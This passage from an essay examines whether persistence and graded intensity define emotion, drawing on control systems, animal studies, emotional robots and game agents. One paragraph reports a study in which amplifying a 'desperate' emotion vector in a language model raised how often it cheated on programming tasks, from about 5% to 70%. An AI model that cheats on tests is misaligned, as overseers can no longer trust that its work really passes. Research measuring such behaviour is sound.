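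Slime Mold Time Mold therefore defines an emotion as the error signal in a "behavioral biological control system". This specifies which controllers have emotions. The body regulates copper in the blood without any outward behaviour, so the definition assigns no emotion to that process. A household thermostat acts on the world outside it, so only the word "biological" excludes it. The blog gives no reason for that restriction, even though it introduces the theory with a thermostat. It also places emotions in conscious awareness, which brings back the feeling that Anderson and Adolphs wanted to leave out of the definition.

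An error is graded but does not persist. Like the output of a proportional controller, fear should end as soon as the perceived danger falls to an acceptable level. If a mouse is still on edge after the dark disc has gone, its estimate of danger must still be above that level, so the persistence comes from the sensor. In this theory, only happiness persists by itself, and Slime Mold Time Mold does not count it as an emotion because behaviour doesn't drive it to zero. Correcting an error creates happiness, which then fades. In the blog's example, 100 points today leave 50 tomorrow and 25 the day after. This decay matches a leaky integrator with a time constant of about 1.4 days. Someone who gained 30 points every day would level off at 60, measured just after each day's gain.

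The evidence is mostly everyday experience, such as the pleasure of drinking a glass of iced water all at once on a hot day compared with sipping it over an hour. The blog also quotes a report that admissions to psychiatric hospitals fell in England during the Blitz, as evidence that people do well when they have serious errors to correct. This is weak support because many other things changed in wartime.

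Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, accepts in *Re SMTM* that feedback control matters but rejects the definition. He points out that angry people often look for further reasons to be angry, and anxious people dwell on everything that could go wrong. Neither behaves like a controller reducing its error. He also thinks pleasure is too varied to be the correction of errors. A brownie sundae might correct a shortage of sugar and fat, but it is hard to say what shortage heroin corrects. If every pleasure implies a shortage, the theory is close to a tautology.

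Byrnes's example from brain research is a group of hunger-related neurons in the hypothalamus. An empty stomach releases a hormone that excites them, while hormones from a full gut and from fat cells inhibit them. The neurons influence pain tolerance, heat production and motivation. Byrnes calls this feedback control in a broad sense, but he finds no clear set point, comparator or error signal in it, only elements that vaguely resemble proportional and integral control. He uses "emotion" roughly for innate reactions in the hypothalamus or brainstem, and "mood" for the special case in which a variable there persists for minutes to hours. That variable need not belong to a homeostatic controller (one that keeps a bodily quantity within limits). He therefore uses persistence to distinguish moods from other emotions, rather than to distinguish emotions from reflexes.

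In *Cognition and Emotion*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2010) assumes that angry people generally try to become less angry and must learn how. Shooing away a fly and settling a quarrel with a spouse both reduce anger, but no gene could specify both actions in advance. He uses this point to distinguish emotional controllers from neutral ones. An emotional controller has an innately preferred level of arousal. Departures from that level, and returns to it, generate reward signals from which the animal learns what to do next time. Neutral controllers, the vast majority in the body, have no such link to learning.

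Gros adds that emotional signals must change how neurons respond, not simply excite them. In his formula, a neuron with input r has the output 1/(1 + e^(θ − βr)), where θ is its threshold and β its gain. With r fixed at 1 and θ at 2, raising β from 1 to 3 raises the output from 0.27 to 0.73. Chemicals such as dopamine, which spread through tissue, produce such changes. The proposal gives a reason for excluding an ordinary thermostat, and an engineer could build a machine that met its requirements. It does not require persistence, though Gros notes that these chemicals can have lasting as well as brief effects.

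### Affect as the rate of progress

Charles Carver and Michael Scheier, two psychologists, proposed that feelings depend on how fast a person is approaching a goal. In the theory of Carver and Scheier (1990), in *Origins and Functions of Positive and Negative Affect*, one control loop reduces the discrepancy between the present situation and the goal. A second loop monitors how quickly the first is succeeding and compares this with an expected rate:

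A = v − v*

Here v is the rate at which the discrepancy shrinks, v* is the expected rate and A is the affect. Suppose a student has ten pages left to write and expects to finish two a day. If she writes three, A is +1 and she feels good. If she writes one, A is −1 and she feels bad, although she is closer to the end. The number of pages left does not change A. This resembles the derivative term in a PID controller, but the second loop has its own set point, v*, so affect is an error in the rate of progress.

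Experiments give the idea some support. Christopher Hsee and Robert Abelson found in 1991 that people's satisfaction with an outcome depended on how fast it was improving as well as on its level. In a 2002 study by Lawrence, Carver and Scheier, volunteers received false feedback on a long task. The feedback ended at the same level for everyone, but it had risen for some and fallen for others, and their moods changed accordingly. A theory in which affect depends only on the remaining error would predict no difference between the groups.

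The theory also predicts that people who are ahead of schedule will ease off. *Control Processes and Affect* (Carver and Scheier, 2012) discusses this coasting and describes a "cruise-control model" of affect. The theory's structure does not exclude cars. A simple cruise control has only the first loop, but one that also compared its acceleration with a planned acceleration would have the second. Carver and Scheier wanted to explain the feelings that people already have, not to determine which controllers have feelings.

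Persistence depends on how the second loop measures speed. If it measured only current speed, affect would vanish when progress returned to the expected rate. If the student judges by her average over the last five days, writing seven pages instead of two on one day raises that average by one page for only five days. The memory is again in the sensor, and its length depends on the time frame, which Carver and Scheier do not specify.

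### Mood as a leaky total

Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, made happiness explicitly cumulative. In the laboratory, 26 volunteers repeatedly chose between a certain amount of money and a gamble. After every few choices they rated how happy they were at that moment. The following equation described their ratings:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

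The sums run over all trials j up to the present trial t. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV is the average amount that a chosen gamble would pay, and RPE, the reward prediction error, is the actual payment minus that average. The four weights, w₀ to w₃, vary from person to person. The decay factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly past events lose their influence.

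Suppose γ is 0.6 and a gamble worth 10 pence on average pays 20, giving a prediction error of 10. Before multiplication by w₃, that error contributes 10 to the sum on that trial, 6 on the next, 3.6 on the one after and about 0.8 five trials after the gamble. A prediction error of 20 would contribute twice as much at every point. Each new total is 0.6 times the old total plus the newest error, so there is no need to remember individual gambles. The sum persists and is graded for the same reason as the leaky integrator that counted puffs of air.

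Participants' happiness depended on recent expectations and on whether recent outcomes had exceeded them. It did not follow their total earnings, which were a running sum of everything they had won. The experiment therefore supports a leaky integrator, in which older events count for less, over a perfect one. The result held for 18,420 people who played a similar game on their phones. Brain scans of the laboratory group also showed activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, that depended on the same quantities. But the stakes were small and the experiment was short, so it is a better model of passing happiness than of a mood that lasts all day.

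Eldar and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, suggested why an animal would need such a total. If several fruit trees in a row bear more than expected, the season is probably improving, and other trees are likely to bear more too. A mood that averages recent surprises can raise the animal's expectations for all the trees before it has visited each one. Mood does this by making new rewards seem larger or smaller than they are. This can create positive feedback, since a good mood makes outcomes seem better than expected, which improves the mood further.

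A 2015 study by Eldar and Yael Niv provides some experimental support for this bias. Volunteers played slot machines before and after a large win or loss on a wheel of fortune. Among people who reported unstable moods, winners later preferred the machines they had played after the win, and losers preferred those they had played before the loss, even though the machines paid equally well. The effect was weak or absent in other people. It resembles the shaken honeybees' response to ambiguous odours.

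Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2022), in *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage*, model mood as a leaky total of advantages rather than surprises. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent could expect on average in that situation. Suppose a commuter's routes usually take 30 minutes and she finds one that takes 20. Her choice has an advantage of 10 minutes. If every route takes 20 minutes because it is a public holiday, she is pleasantly surprised, but her choice has no advantage. Mood could speed up learning as momentum does in computer optimisation, where each adjustment continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. The paper shows that the model can account for earlier findings, such as people feeling worse when they learn what a rejected option would have paid, but it does not test the model with a new experiment.

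None of these models includes a criterion for which systems have moods. A learning program that used momentum in this way would contain the same variable, which its programmer would probably call a momentum term rather than a mood.

### The slow after-reaction

*An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (1974), by Richard Solomon and John Corbit, focuses on what people feel when an experience ends. Novice parachutists are terrified during the fall and look stunned for a few minutes after landing. Experienced ones are only tense or eager beforehand, but their exhilaration afterwards can last for hours. The paper explains this with two processes. The first, a, follows the stimulus closely. It triggers an opposite process, b, which builds up and fades slowly. In their account, the person feels the difference, a − b.

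A leaky integrator can model b. Suppose a frightening stimulus holds a at 10 for ten minutes, and b approaches half of a with a time constant of 5 minutes. The fear starts at 10 and falls to 5.7 by the end of the ten minutes, as b rises to 4.3. When the stimulus stops, a drops to zero but b remains, so the person feels 4.3 units of relief, which shrink to 1.6 over the next five minutes. The heated room overshot in the same way when someone shut the window after a long draught.

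But the heating controller overshoots by the same amount every time, whereas in Solomon and Corbit's theory b strengthens with repetition. If b approached 80% of a instead of half, the fear would end at 3.1 and the relief would begin at 6.9. The controller would therefore have to change over weeks as well as minutes, which a single leaky integrator with fixed constants cannot do. The theory also distinguishes two kinds of persistence that the criterion treats alike. After the fall, the opposite of fear persists, and an experimenter who recorded only that the parachutist was still aroused would miss the reversal. Solomon and Corbit supported the theory with evidence from parachutists, dogs given shocks and people addicted to drugs. They did not say whether a machine with the same two processes would feel anything.

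### Emotions in robots, game characters and learning agents

*Fundamentals of Mathematical Theory of Emotional Robots* (Pensky and Chernikov, 2010) defines a robot's emotion as a function of time that starts at zero, rises to a single peak and returns to zero without changing sign. Half a cycle of a sine wave is one example. Under this definition, the emotion must end no later than its stimulus, so it cannot persist in the sense used by Anderson and Adolphs.

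The rule is hard to implement because software can't predict when a stimulus will end. Pensky and Chernikov therefore give another version in which the emotion begins only after the stimulus ends. They say this doesn't require revising the theory, so their mathematics evidently depends little on whether an emotion accompanies its cause or follows it.

The robot's "education", its relatively stable attitude towards the stimulus, does last. Each emotion contributes the area under its curve, and the robot retains a fraction θ of its earlier education. If each emotion contributes 10 and θ is 0.8, education rises from 10 to 18 and then 24.4, but can never exceed 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50. Pensky and Chernikov prove that this ceiling exists and call it satiety. They also prove that a robot with no further emotions forgets exponentially. Both results are standard properties of a leaky integrator. The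 lasting attitude in their theory is closer to the hens' learned aversion than to a passing fright.

Designers of game characters usually build persistence into the emotion itself. *GAMYGDALA* (Popescu, Broekens and van Someren, 2014) describes a program that gives emotions to characters in computer games. The designer lists a character's goals and the importance of each. When an event changes the chance of achieving a goal, the program multiplies the change by the goal's importance to get the intensity of an emotion. If a dragon lowers a villager's chance of survival by 0.6, and survival has an importance of 1, fear rises by 0.6. The emotion then fades according to a decay function that the designer chooses. If it keeps 80% of its strength each second, fear will be 0.31 after three seconds, and a second dragon will add to what is left. A game designer has enough reason to include the decay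 because it makes the villager more believable than one whose fear vanishes at once.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, some researchers give the agent bodily needs. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines a drive as a measure of how far the agent's internal variables are from their set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive. If the drive is the square of an energy deficit, a meal that reduces the deficit from 6 to 3 brings a reward of 36 − 9 = 27. The same meal brings a reward of only 9 when it reduces the deficit from 3 to 0, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier agent. The model contains the first two candidates for affect, since the drive is an error that lasts as long as the deficit, and the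 reward depends on the change in that error and ends with the meal.

### How simple an emotion-like controller can be

In *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, Borotschnig (2025) asks whether a machine could have emotion-like control without the features that leading theories associate with consciousness. He requires considerably more than a drive for such control. In his design, the system sorts situations into categories and derives affect from its current needs and its memories of similar situations. It uses the combined affect to choose a general policy, such as approaching or fleeing, and turns the policy into a specific action. It then evaluates the result and stores the episode with an emotional tag.

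His example is an agent moving through a crowd with a need for company and a need for independence. Suppose its present needs give a mildly unpleasant value of −0.1, and it remembers two similar crowds, tagged −0.8 and −0.2. If the first is the closer match and gets a weight of 0.75, leaving 0.25 for the second, the memories contribute −0.65. Averaging this with the present value gives −0.375, which might make the agent favour avoidance. The agent gets only this "hunch" and a bias towards certain policies from memory, not the details of what happened.

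Each component can be very simple. A fixed set of bins can sort the situations, a weighted sum can convert needs into affect, and the memory only needs to find the nearest matches. Borotschnig's criteria require neither training nor language. They exclude variables that someone has merely named "fear" and purely reactive machines, so neither the heating controller nor the villager's decaying number would qualify. He accepts that his threshold is partly a matter of definition. The working example shows that a machine with simple components can meet the requirements, but not that these are the right requirements for emotion.

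Persistence is missing from the requirements. The basic controller calculates its affect afresh at each step, from present needs and retrieved memories, and the previous step's affect does not enter the calculation. A fright can influence it later only if a similar situation brings back the memory. Borotschnig offers a lasting mood as an optional extra, with this rule:

z̄(t) = γ z̄(t − 1) + (1 − γ) z(t)

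Here z(t) is the affect at step t, z̄(t) is the mood, and γ is a constant between 0.9 and 0.99. Subtracting the previous mood from both sides gives:

z̄(t) − z̄(t − 1) = −(1 − γ) z̄(t − 1) + (1 − γ) z(t)

The left side is the change in mood during one step. The first term on the right removes a fixed fraction of the stored mood, and the second adds a fixed fraction of the present affect. This is a step-by-step version of the leaky integrator's equation, dx/dt = −x/τ + s(t). The time constant is −1/ln γ steps, or about 9.5 steps for γ = 0.9 and 99.5 for γ = 0.99. At one step per second, these are about 10 and 100 seconds, well within the duration that Adolphs and Andler specify for emotions.

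The mood starts at zero, and the table shows it after an emotion has stayed at a constant level for ten steps and then stopped.

| | Affect 0.5, γ = 0.9 | Affect 1, γ = 0.9 | Affect 1, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the emotion stops | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 10 steps later | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 20 steps later | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The mood is graded and persists. With the larger γ it lasts longer but takes longer to build up, so a brief emotion barely affects it. The happiness equation, the robot's education and the villager's fear all follow the same rule, except for the factor that scales the input. Borotschnig calls the mood a "leaky buffer". A programmer can add it to Borotschnig's controller, or to a thermostat, with one line of code.

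### Emotion concepts in a language model

Training on human text has given the large language models behind chatbots something that resembles an emotion variable, though nobody programmed one into them. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studied one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. The team had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them an "emotion vector", a direction in the activations, and they could measure how strongly any piece of text activated it.

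The activations are graded. When a user reported taking a painkiller and feeling great, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers if the dose was 8,000 milligrams than if it was 1,000. The vectors also influence behaviour. The team gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, and added or subtracted the "desperate" vector as it worked. The model cheated in about 5% of attempts with the strongest subtraction and about 70% with the strongest addition. Because the model either cheats or does not in each attempt, these results show a graded probability of cheating rather than a graded response, as with the ten flies.

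*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, a 2026 replication, found similar vectors in two smaller open models. The main dimension along which each model's vectors differed correlated with valence, at 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other. These correlations are evidence of organised emotion concepts, but they don't measure how long any of those concepts stays active.

On persistence, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the next one, whoever it belongs to. When a user writes frantically and the model replies calmly, the "calm" vector becomes active on the reply. When a text mentions two people with different emotions and later refers back to one of them, that person's emotion becomes active again. The researchers contrast this with a person who stays sad after devastating news, even while reading a cheerful sentence.

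Some context does carry over. In one test, a user said that a marriage had been going well in one version and badly in the other, then described plans for an anniversary party in identical words. The model's late layers still differed between the versions during the identical part, though only slightly by the end. The difference grew again just before the model's reply, where it would affect what the model wrote.

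Sofroniew and colleagues also searched directly for a lasting state. They generated dialogues in which a character had a stated emotion but hid it or talked about something else, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the activations. The classifier was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing among the 15 emotions. On ordinary documents, however, it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues rather than a lasting state, but they do not rule out a state that their methods missed.

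They doubt, however, that persistence is a sensible requirement for a language model. A brain has to keep a signal going or lose it, but a language model's attention mechanism can look up earlier parts of the conversation whenever they become relevant, so the model can respond consistently without keeping an emotion active in between. By the earlier definition, the stimulus hasn't ended, since the upsetting message is still in the text the model is processing, much as wet feathers stay cold. A stricter test would remove the message and everything the model had stored while processing it, then check whether the activations for later, neutral text still differed.

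Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, are less willing to drop the requirement. They describe an emotion as lasting longer than a reflex but not as long as a mood, and as reorganising attention, decisions and motivation during that time. In their view, Claude's vectors alter what it writes, as any other feature of the context would, without any sustained change in how it processes information. Part of their argument is that the network's structure stays the same from one token to the next. This alone doesn't rule out a sustained change, because what the attention mechanism picks out depends on the activations, which the vectors change. But the experiments with added vectors measured the model's choices and writing, so a shift in attention that outlasted its cause would have to be shown separately. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept that a language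 model had emotions if someone demonstrated such a shift.

*Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model starts each request from a blank state, and that a chat program creates the appearance of continuity by resending earlier messages or using a separate memory. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) notes that existing memory systems store what happened but not the emotional state that accompanied it. It proposes putting the emotion vectors back into the model, which would work somewhat like the emotional tags in Borotschnig's controller. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts that external memory gives a model some persistence, but distinguishes retrieving a past event as text from letting it change the system's present affect, values and view of itself. For example, a model can write convincingly about shame without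 carrying forward anything that would make it a continuing state.

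## The argument that the criteria let in too much, and the replies

Borotschnig's mood variable, the game villager's fading fear and the integral term of a heating controller are all quantities that build up and take time to come down. If persistence and graded intensity are enough to make an internal state an emotion, then all three are emotions. Set out in steps, the objection is:

1. A functional definition applies to anything that has the listed properties, whatever the thing is made of and whether or not it feels anything.
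2. The listed properties of an emotion are persistence and graded intensity.
3. The integral term of a heating controller has both properties.
4. By this definition, therefore, the controller has an emotion.
5. A heating controller has no emotion.
6. Persistence and graded intensity are therefore not sufficient for emotion.

The reasoning is valid, so a defender of the criteria has to dispute a premise or accept the conclusion. Anderson and Adolphs's restriction to the central nervous system helps little, because the argument works just as well if the brain's eye-position integrator replaces the controller.

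### Sufficient, necessary or merely evidence

A property is sufficient for emotion if everything that has it has an emotion, and necessary if nothing has an emotion without it. A property that is neither can still be evidence. Some people with influenza have no fever, and many people with a fever don't have influenza, but doctors still take temperatures because fever is more common among people with influenza. The heating controller is a counterexample only to the claim that persistence and graded intensity are sufficient, and has no bearing on whether every emotion has them.

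Rolls defines emotions by rewards and punishers. In *What Is an Emotion?* (2018), he asks whether any emotions arise without a reward or punisher, which would show that these are not necessary, and whether any rewards or punishers cause no emotion, which would show that they are not sufficient. *Emotion, representation, and consciousness* (2000) also challenges his account on sufficiency, objecting that reinforcement and causation are not enough by themselves to define emotion.

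Many things show both persistence and graded intensity without being emotions, such as the scratch reflex and a struck bell. Emotions that lack either property are harder to find, though Adolphs and Andler don't treat either as strictly necessary.

A definition that admits too much can also make claims about emotion trivial. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, the philosopher and AI researcher Sloman (2004) discusses the popular claim that intelligence requires emotion. The claim is trivially true if "emotion" covers every goal and preference, since an agent needs preferences in order to choose. Sloman thinks the claim is false if the word covers only states in which one part of a mind disrupts another, because such states can interfere with sensible decisions.

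The claim that fruit flies have emotions has a similar problem. If it means only that flies have an internal state that builds up with each passing shadow and fades slowly, the evidence for it is good, but a stone also warms up in the sun and cools slowly afterwards. Persistence and graded intensity do little to support the more striking claim that flies have something like human fear.

Sloman also criticises the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's well-known inference that intelligence requires emotion. The inference rests on the fact that damage to the frontal lobes impairs both, but both may depend on a common mechanism. Integration could be such a mechanism, since fear, a steady gaze and the swimming of bacteria may all depend on it without having much else in common.

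### A list that was never a definition

Adolphs and Andler can reply that they never defined emotion by persistence and graded intensity, since in 2018 they offered only a method and thought it was too early to define emotion. Adolphs has since circulated draft chapters of a book titled *A functionalist theory of emotion*, so he may now be willing to offer a theory.

In his published comment on Adolphs and Andler, Scarantino objected that they had drawn their list of features from platitudes about emotion. He argued that a theory built on the features emotions ordinarily seem to have would describe the everyday concept of emotion, whereas they wanted the concept that the best future science would use. He compared the features to folk beliefs about the stars and planets, which gave astronomers something to investigate but did not have to be preserved. He also expected the everyday concept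 to split, so that one theory might cover intense, brief states found in many species and another might cover milder, longer ones that depend on language.

Adolphs and Andler replied that research has to start somewhere. They also doubted that there are many platitudes about emotion like the one that a person who expects rain and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella. They saw no need to break up the concept of emotion either, because persistence and intensity are continuous variables, and research can discover whether emotions cluster along them.

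This is a reasonable defence of a single science of emotion, but it weakens persistence and graded intensity as criteria. Every internal state outlasts its cause, if only by a few milliseconds, and has some strength. The heating controller's integral term also has a place on both scales. Without a cut-off, the scales describe how emotions differ from one another but don't separate emotions from anything else.

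Scarantino's other challenge was about history. According to Adolphs and Andler, what a state is for depends on how it arose, whether through evolution, learning or engineering. An exact physical copy of a person that formed by chance a moment ago would therefore have no emotions, at least until it had interacted with the world for a while. Scarantino objected that Adolphs and Andler's alien scientists infer emotions from what creatures do now, and the copy would do all the same things. Adolphs and Andler answered that without a history nobody can tell a proper function from a malfunction. A rat's fear in a laboratory experiment does nothing for its survival, but it is the same state that helped rats survive in the wild.

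Requiring that a function come from design or natural selection excludes the warm stone, since neither shaped it to store heat. The requirement doesn't exclude the heating controller, because an engineer added the integral term to remove a lasting error.

The psychologist Barrett argues in *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion* that definitions of emotion are always stipulations, whatever researchers call them. An experimenter who shocks a rat and measures its freezing can learn about fear only by assuming that shocks cause fear and that fear causes freezing. Similarly, Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues could observe that flies kept to the wall after the tapping stopped, but they needed the list of primitives to connect this persistence with emotion.

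Barrett adds that functions are human inferences. An observer can establish that widened eyes take in a larger field of view, but saying that they widen to detect threats is an interpretation. Persistence and grading are fairly safe from this criticism because an experimenter can measure both with a clock and a ruler, without attributing any goal to the animal, which is also why a machine can meet them so easily.

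Criteria can be useful even if they start as stipulations. Sloman points out that physicists define force, mass and energy largely by their relations to one another within a theory, and that they refined these concepts as the theory improved. But if Adolphs and Andler are right that they offered no definition, the provisional 2014 list can't serve as a test for emotion, though Paul and Mendl use it as one. Persistence and graded intensity are at most evidence of emotion, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have produced them.

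### How much the evidence is worth

Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose an experimenter finds a state in a little-studied animal that both persists and is graded. Beforehand, she thought it equally likely that the state was an emotion or an ordinary reflex. She expects 95% of emotions to show both properties, but only 20% of reflexes. Out of 100 emotions and 100 reflexes, 95 emotions and 20 reflexes would pass the test, so the probability that a state that passes is an emotion is:

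95 / (95 + 20) = 0.83

A colleague then suggests that the rival explanation is not an ordinary reflex but an integrator without emotion, like the one for eye position. Perhaps 90% of these would pass. The calculation becomes:

95 / (95 + 90) = 0.51

The experiment has raised her confidence from 50% to 51%. Only the rival explanation has changed, since the animal, the measurements and the expectations about emotion are the same as before.

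Even the 83% may be too high. If persistence and grading each occurred independently in 45% of reflexes, about 20% of reflexes would show both. But Anderson and Adolphs suspected that a single mechanism may produce both. If the two always occurred together, 45% of reflexes would show both, and the probability of an emotion would be only 68%. The table also gives the probabilities for a state that does not show both properties.

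| Rival explanation | Rivals that show both properties | Probability of emotion if the state shows both | Probability of emotion if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex, with independent properties | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| Reflex, with properties that always occur together | 45% | 68% | 8% |
| Integrator without emotion | 90% | 51% | 33% |

When the alternative is an integrator, failing the test lowers the probability of emotion by 17 percentage points, while passing raises it by only one. On these numbers, the criteria are better at ruling emotions out than at finding them. This conclusion assumes that 95% of emotions have both properties, which is close to treating the properties as necessary.

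The conclusion also depends on how likely emotion seemed beforehand. Someone who gives a heating controller a 1 in 1,000 chance of having an emotion should raise it only to about 1 in 950 after learning that its integral term persists and is graded. Most people think a mouse is far more likely to have emotions, even before any experiment, because of its brain, its ancestry and the rest of its behaviour. If they then accept fear in the mouse but not in the controller, persistence and grading do not explain the difference.

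Better observation of behaviour can't remove the difficulty entirely. Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, argues that infinitely many internal designs could produce any given behaviour, even over a whole lifetime. An inherited escape reaction may look just like the escape of an animal that understands the danger. He proposes considering only designs that could have evolved and could run on biological material. This would make some rival designs less likely from the start, but not the integrator, which has evolved several times.

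In *Do bots feel bad?*, the philosopher Williams (2026) sees a similar problem in studies of language models. In one study he discusses, Ren and colleagues showed each model pairs of conversations, formatted as though it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier or less sad. The answers were consistent enough for the team to rank the conversations on a single scale, which they interpreted as a measure of functional pleasure and pain. Williams argues that this kind of evidence doesn't adequately distinguish pleasure and pain from preferences, value judgements or role-play.

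### Counting the whole list

Another reply is that persistence and graded intensity are only part of a list, and an emotion needs the other features too. Adolphs and Andler do describe their features as a package. On this view, a heating controller with only those two features would not meet the criteria.

The controller would fail if every feature were required, but they ask only for most of them. Scarantino's summary of their list has eight items, so a simple majority would be five, and an engineer could easily add some of the missing ones. Communication is on the list, for example, and a warning light communicates the state of a boiler. But Adolphs doesn't decide cases by counting features. He excludes hunger because it isn't about anything in the surroundings. Evidently some features matter more to him than others, and the list doesn't give their weights.

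Another question is how detailed the functional role should be, which Williams discusses as the "specificity problem". A very general role applies to heating controllers. One that includes everything emotions do in people excludes octopuses, because they lack human facial expressions. Williams suspects that no single level of detail is right for every purpose. A hospital choosing an AI system would want to know whether anything in it worked like panic, whether or not the system felt it, while someone worried about the system's suffering would need to know more.

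Suppose we add one of the other features to the numerical example, that 80% of emotions but only 10% of integrators have it, and that it is independent of persistence and grading. Finding this feature alone would raise the probability of emotion from 50% to 88.9%, and finding persistence and grading as well would raise it to 89.4%. The longer list may well separate emotion from control, but if so, persistence and grading contribute about half a percentage point in this example, and the argument depends on whichever further conditions a controller can't easily meet.

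### A minimal emotion in the thermostat

A determined functionalist can accept that the controller has a very simple emotion and attribute resistance to the idea to habit. *Functional Emotion Without Character* defends something close to this view, attributing "grounded affect" to simple robots built around homeostatic drives. These robots have internal variables that track conditions affecting whether the robot can keep running, and that directly change what it does next. Even this account would not cover a household thermostat, because a thermostat can keep working in a cold room.

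Sloman offers a general notion of fear that could apply to insects, rabbits and people. Fear in this sense is a state in which mechanisms detect a need to avoid, escape or prevent some possible harm. But he warns against assuming that all such states share an ingredient, in the way that all oxides contain oxygen. He also doubts that the ordinary concept is definite enough to settle whether a fly is afraid when it dodges a hand, or a woodlouse when it rolls into a ball. If so, the question about the thermostat may have no answer, rather than a positive one.

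Whether an organism counts as having emotion depends on the definition used. Paul and Mendl compare three definitions, including Anderson and Adolphs's and Rolls's. Rolls's requires that an animal can learn a new, arbitrary action for a reward. An inborn response doesn't count, so under Rolls's definition a single-celled organism that swims towards food has no emotion, however long its chemical record of the food lasts.

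This kind of learning is harder to demonstrate than it seems. Pigeons will keep pecking at a lit key that signals food even when each peck cancels the food, so their pecking is at least partly an automatic response to the signal. In a better test, guinea pigs learned to turn their heads either left or right at the sound of a buzzer, and could then learn to turn the other way.

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine set a stricter requirement, which Paul and Mendl treat as a third definition. For them, emotion is what connects an animal's needs to actions it performs to get a particular outcome. In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The experimenters then made one food unpleasant by pairing it with injections that caused sickness, and the rats cut back mainly on the action that had produced that food. In another experiment,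 rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. When they later became hungry, they pressed no more than before unless they had already tasted the food while hungry. They apparently had to learn from experience how good the food was when they were hungry.

| Definition | What the animal must show | Which animals qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Adolphs | The four emotion primitives | Many, including fruit flies and perhaps roundworms |
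| Rolls | Learning of a new, arbitrary action for a reward | Rats, guinea pigs and probably many others, though few have had a suitable test |
| Dickinson and Balleine | Action for a particular outcome, whose value the animal learns by experience | Rats, and probably many other mammals and birds |

Paul and Mendl don't think any of these definitions is superior. They compare emotion to an onion, with layers that evolved at different times. Where to draw the line is therefore partly a convention, but once a researcher has chosen a definition, it is a factual question which species meet it, and often a difficult one to investigate.

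Some conventions are also more useful than others. In *Is Emotion a Natural Kind*, the philosopher Paul Griffiths compares emotion to jade. "Jade" is the name of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and geologists have to study each separately to explain how it forms or predict where it lies. A category that contained fear, the eye-position signal and the temperature of a stone would have the same defect. An engineer could say something true of every member, such as how quickly it decays, but nobody could use the category to predict what a frightened animal will do next.

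Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz (2005), in *The architectural basis of affective states and processes*, recommend basing mental concepts on the kinds of components a system has and what each component does. The choice of the word "emotion" would still be a matter of convention, but this approach would distinguish the heating controller from the mouse. Someone can consistently say that the controller has a minimal emotion, but must then accept that "this animal has emotions" may mean very little, which is the triviality that Sloman complained of.

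### Whether emotion requires feeling

Many people would say that the heating controller has no emotion because it feels nothing, and that no list of causes and effects could settle the matter. Researchers have not resolved this dispute. The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* describes how more than 170 authors worked together to find out why emotion researchers disagree so much about their terms, and traced the disagreements to differences in goals and assumptions.

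Everyday usage doesn't settle whether an emotion must be felt. Sloman notes that some people think an emotion must by definition be experienced, while others find it obvious that a man can be angry or infatuated without knowing it, even when his friends can tell. But such cases don't prove that unfelt emotions exist, since the man may feel something without recognising it as anger.

Scarantino agrees with Adolphs and Andler on this point. He regards the link between emotion and feeling as folk psychology that need not constrain a scientific theory. Adolphs and Andler allow that some organisms may have emotions without being capable of conscious experience, while others may have emotions only when they are conscious of them. They consider this an empirical question that nobody yet has a good method for answering.

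Requiring feeling excludes the heating controller only if we assume that it feels nothing. That assumption is safe, but persistence and grading can't confirm it, and they can't establish whether a fly feels anything either. Anyone who adopts this reply therefore gives up on identifying emotions by those two properties alone. They also still need some functional account, because even combined with persistence and grading, feeling doesn't distinguish emotions from other conscious states. The afterimage of a lamp, for example, is conscious, outlasts the lamp and is stronger after a brighter one, but it is not an emotion.

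## Requiring one state with many causes and many effects

Generalisation is the obvious condition to add, because Adolphs relies on it when persistence and grading give the wrong answer, as they do for the hunting zebrafish. One part of the condition, that a state carries over from one situation to the next, adds little, because Anderson and Adolphs describe this as a consequence of persistence. The other part, that one state has many kinds of cause and many kinds of effect, is more demanding, and a heating controller with one sensor and one boiler does not meet it.

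### Fan-in and fan-out

A tiger, a bear, a person with a gun or just the expectation of such a threat can frighten someone, and the fear can make them hide, run or fight. Adolphs calls this pattern a "fan-in/fan-out" architecture. Adolphs and Andler think it explains why behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to link stimuli directly to responses, failed. Linking ten kinds of threat directly to six kinds of response takes 60 connections. If all the threats feed one internal state that drives all the responses, 16 are enough, and an eleventh threat needs one new connection instead of six.

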